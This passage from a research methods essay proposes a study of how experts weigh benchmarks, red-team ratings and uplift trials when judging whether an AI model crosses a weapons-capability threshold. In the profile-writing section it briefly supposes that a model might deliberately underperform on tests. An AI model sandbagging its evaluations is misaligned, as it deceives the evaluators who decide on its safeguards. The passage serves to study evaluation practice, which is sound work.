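A correlation of 0.8 between benchmarks is realistic. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. If all pairs of benchmarks correlated equally, those shares would imply correlations of about 0.78 and 0.75. Red-team ratings and uplift trials may correlate less with benchmarks than benchmarks do with one another, but too few models have had all of these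 tests to tell.

### Writing the profiles

Because real decisions are scarce, researchers could invent AI models and describe each one in a short profile. For the novice-weapons threshold, the five indicators could be a biology benchmark, agentic tasks, a red-team rating, an uplift trial and a rating by the company's own biologists after using the model. One profile might read: 88% on the benchmark, 18 of 40 agentic tasks completed, an average red-team rating of 5 out of 10, 12% of novices successful with the model and 8% without it, and a rating of 6 out of 10 from the company's biologists. Every profile would state that testers found no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed, because evaluators might otherwise make different assumptions about this.

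The profiles should give figures, not labels such as "high" or "moderate", because whoever picks the label does part of the judging. Many researchers use labels anyway. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. In two-thirds of those that invented their cases and drew on Brunswik's ideas, the researchers had interpreted the indicator values for the judges.

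Each evaluator would rate 80 profiles and, a week later, rate 20 of them again in a different order. At three minutes each, the 100 ratings would take five hours. This is a normal workload for such research, since judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis made 88 judgments on average. It is also feasible for security experts, since Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware model.

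Evaluators would take far longer to judge full evidence than a profile. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, three doctoral candidates needed an average of 1.47 hours to annotate each sample. At that rate, 80 cases would take an evaluator about 118 hours.

About 20 evaluators would be enough, similar to the average of 19 in the meta-analysis. They should have experience making capability decisions, because the study tries to capture a settled way of weighing the evidence, which novices don't have. Recruiting them might be the hardest part of the study, since few people make these decisions and most of them work for AI companies or the organisations that test their models.

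### Ratings, verdicts and stated weights

For each profile, evaluators would rate from 0 to 100 how much the AI model could help a novice make a known weapon. They would also estimate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and give a yes-or-no verdict. The profiles would leave out safeguards and release dates so that evaluators' views about those don't affect their judgment of danger.

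The verdict is necessary because the real decision is yes or no. Dhami and colleagues criticise researchers who measure such decisions only on a continuous scale, as in the study that asked family doctors how likely they were to prescribe a drug. The ratings are also useful because they give more information for estimating weights, and comparing them with the verdicts shows each evaluator's cut-off. An evaluator who says yes whenever the probability exceeds 30% is acting as if a miss were 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

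A survey about AI persuasion shows why researchers need many ratings per person. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports that the researchers first asked experts to estimate every variable in their risk model, which was too slow and too detailed. They then asked for one overall judgment of each scenario, with a list of factors to consider. The experts found this mentally taxing, and the researchers couldn't tell afterwards which factors had driven the rankings. A lens-model study also uses overall judgments, but it can separate the effects of the factors because each evaluator judges dozens of cases in which the factors vary.

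After judging the last profile, evaluators would divide 100 points among the five indicators to show how much each had influenced them. Asking them earlier might lead them to try to follow the weights they had declared.

### Fitting the weights

Researchers would fit a regression to each evaluator's ratings, then fit a group model that pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the average. If evaluators' true weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average weight across 20 evaluators would have a standard error of about 0.04.

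They would also need to check that the individual weights are reproducible. When Chen and colleagues estimated each chatbot user's weights from two random halves of that person's few conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. With 80 uncorrelated profiles and the same standard deviation of 0.15, estimates from the two halves would correlate at about 0.68. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), then gives a reliability of 0.81 for weights estimated from all 80 profiles.

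Some apparent disagreement between evaluators would still be noise. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which estimates the weights of 19 AI judges, measures this noise by simulating verdicts from judges with identical weights and then fitting the weights again. If real evaluators' fitted weights differ no more than those of the simulated judges, the differences are not evidence that the evaluators weigh the indicators differently.

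The 20 repeated profiles help separate carelessness from a rule that isn't a weighted sum. If an evaluator adds up the indicators with some random error, two ratings of the same profile should correlate at Rs², or 0.64 when consistency is 0.8. If they correlate at 0.9 instead, only 10% of the variation in the ratings is random, and another 26% follows some pattern that the weighted sum can't describe. Twenty repeats are too few to establish this for one person (the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from 0.28 to 0.84), but they would give a useful average for the group.

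#### Testing for vetoes

Invented profiles can also show whether evaluators treat one low score as a veto, which Anthropic's published decision on new weapons left unclear. Suppose a profile's five rescaled scores are 90, 80, 80, 80 and 90, which average 84. Lowering the red-team score from 80 to 10 reduces the average to 70. If the cutoff is 60, an evaluator who weighs all five scores equally would still say the model had crossed the threshold, but one who treats a low red-team score as a veto would say it hadn't.

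About ten such pairs, spread across the indicators, would show which weaknesses evaluators treat as disqualifying. Researchers could then fit three formulas to each evaluator's ratings: a weighted sum, the lowest of the five scores ("all must pass") and the highest ("any one triggers"). They should compare the formulas on profiles left out of the fitting, since a more flexible formula will always fit the original profiles better.

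### Uncorrelated or realistic profiles

Profiles with uncorrelated indicators give the most precise weights, but some of them describe unrealistic models. Brunswik objected to experiments of this kind and compared some artificial cases to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". His alternative, which he called representative design, was to sample situations from the real environment as carefully as researchers sample people.

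Even Brunswik's followers often ignore this advice. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in his tradition that used invented cases. In 33 of them, researchers combined the indicator values in a factorial design, which removes the natural correlations between indicators, and they never screened out the unrealistic combinations.

It is unclear whether using unrealistic cases distorts the captured weights. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared realistic and unrealistic cases, with mixed results. In one, seven livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when they judged 64 invented pigs on paper, but fewer than three when they judged photographs of eight pigs. A regression on eight pigs could hardly have detected more than two or three influences, which weakens the contrast. In another study, 62 students rated cars, and two of the weights differed between the realistic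 and unrealistic sets, but both sets of weights predicted the students' ratings of other cars equally well.

How researchers express the weights also matters. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (Lane, Murphy and Marques, 1982) captured the weights of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between indicators. Standardised weights changed with the pattern, but raw-score weights (the change in rating for each extra point on an indicator) did not change significantly. With only 14 people, the study could have missed a modest change. But if raw-score weights do stay the same across patterns, researchers could capture them with uncorrelated profiles and then calculate matching using the correlations between indicators in real models.

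Vetoes are also much easier to detect when the profiles have uncorrelated scores. If an evaluator's rating always equals the lowest of five uncorrelated scores, the best weighted sum correlates with those ratings at only 0.67. If the scores correlate with each other at 0.8, that correlation rises to 0.97, and researchers would probably mistake the veto for simple addition.

Brunswik sometimes compromised. In a 1937 experiment on how people judge faces, he and a colleague dropped the unrealistic combinations of features and kept the rest. Researchers could do the same by generating uncorrelated profiles and asking two experienced evaluators to strike out any that no real model could have. If this raised the average correlation to 0.2, the standard error would rise only from 0.070 to 0.074. The evaluators shouldn't be too strict, since a real model can be strong in one area and weak in another.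 *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

The study could then add 20 profiles with realistic correlations, which would take each evaluator another hour. If the weights estimated from the 80 artificial profiles also predict the ratings of these 20, using artificial profiles probably did little to distort the results. Dhami and colleagues note that researchers often recommend such a check on realistic cases but rarely carry it out.

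### What to count as the right answer

Everything so far describes how evaluators weigh the indicators. To find out whether they weigh them well, researchers need a criterion, and each of the three available has a serious weakness.

Later measurements of real models are the only direct evidence about real abilities. But outcomes such as novices' success in a laboratory are only proxies for harm, and they have been measured for very few models. With 12 models, a measured achievement of 0.55 would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.85, so researchers couldn't be sure the evaluators did better than chance.

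A panel of experts with fuller evidence could supply more answers. The panel would read complete transcripts without knowing which company made a model or what the evaluators had concluded. It would need real models, or very detailed invented ones. Its members might share the evaluators' mistakes, in which case high matching would show only that the two groups think alike.

If researchers use a panel, its members should probably rate separate questions before anyone combines the answers. The SciHazard annotators rated how executable a harmful answer was, how much new risk it added, and how harmful it was overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.81 and 0.77 for the first two ratings but only 0.57 for overall harmfulness. Agreement on a composite of the first two was 0.83. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, and whoever chooses the composite's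 formula also chooses the weights that the study will treat as correct.

In a simulated world, researchers know the correct weights because they set them. Evaluators might read in a briefing that attackers can obtain materials and instructions but lack hands-on skill. The researchers would calculate each invented model's danger by giving the uplift trial a large weight and the benchmark a small one, then adding some random variation. The study would measure how well evaluators turn their understanding of a threat into weights, but not whether they understand the real threat.

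Simulation also lets researchers test whether evaluators adapt when conditions change, which real data can't do. A different briefing could describe attackers who have good laboratory skills but lack knowledge, so that the benchmark deserves more weight. If evaluators used much the same weights after both briefings, that would be strong evidence against the claim that experts adapt.

The simulated world is the best place to start because it needs no dangerous information and can produce as many cases as the study requires. A panel could then assess a smaller number of real models, and researchers could add measured outcomes as they accumulate.

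### Comparing five ways to decide

The same data can show whether an explicit rule would do better than the evaluators. Researchers would fit any weights on half of the profiles and compare all the methods on the other half. They would score each method by its correlation with the criterion and by its total misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each kind of error is.

| Method | Result in its favour | Result against it |
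|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | Evaluators beat both equal weights and the models of their own judgments | They lose to equal weights even with full evidence |
| Equal weights | The plain average matches or beats most evaluators | It fails when one indicator is saturated or one skill is essential |
| Model of the judge | It clearly beats the evaluator it copies | It only ties with the evaluator, or loses |
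| Preset rule | It makes fewer costly errors than evaluators do, even in worlds its designers didn't foresee | It misses dangers that evaluators catch |
| Experts rate, a formula combines | The formula beats the same experts' overall ratings | The overall ratings are as accurate |

A separate group would have to write the preset rule before seeing any profiles. Under this rule, the threshold might count as crossed if the uplift trial shows a gain of at least 10 percentage points, or if the red-team and agentic scores both reach 60. The study would then test whether the rule does better than the evaluators, both in a world the rule's writers had been told about and in one they hadn't.

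Short profiles put holistic judgment at a disadvantage, because evaluators who see only five numbers have no information that the formula lacks. Researchers would therefore need a second stage with perhaps 20 full dossiers, including red-team transcripts in which evaluators could notice something important that the formula misses. At the SciHazard pace, each evaluator would need about 30 hours to review these dossiers.

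The study could also use the dossiers to test Einhorn's division of labour. Half of the evaluators would give only an overall rating for the first ten dossiers and rate only the features of the other ten. The rest would do the reverse, so nobody's overall rating of a dossier could be influenced by having just rated its features. With only 20 dossiers, the formula would need equal or preset weights, and the study could detect only a large advantage.

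Equally accurate evaluators may need different remedies. Suppose predictability is 0.8 and C is zero. One evaluator has a matching of 0.70 and a consistency of 0.85, and another has a matching of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.63, so both have an achievement of 0.48. Replacing each evaluator with a model of their own judgments would raise achievement to only 0.56 for the first, but to 0.76 for the second, close to the maximum of 0.80. A company could help the second evaluator by using a formula that copies their weights or by averaging their repeated ratings, but the first would need different weights.
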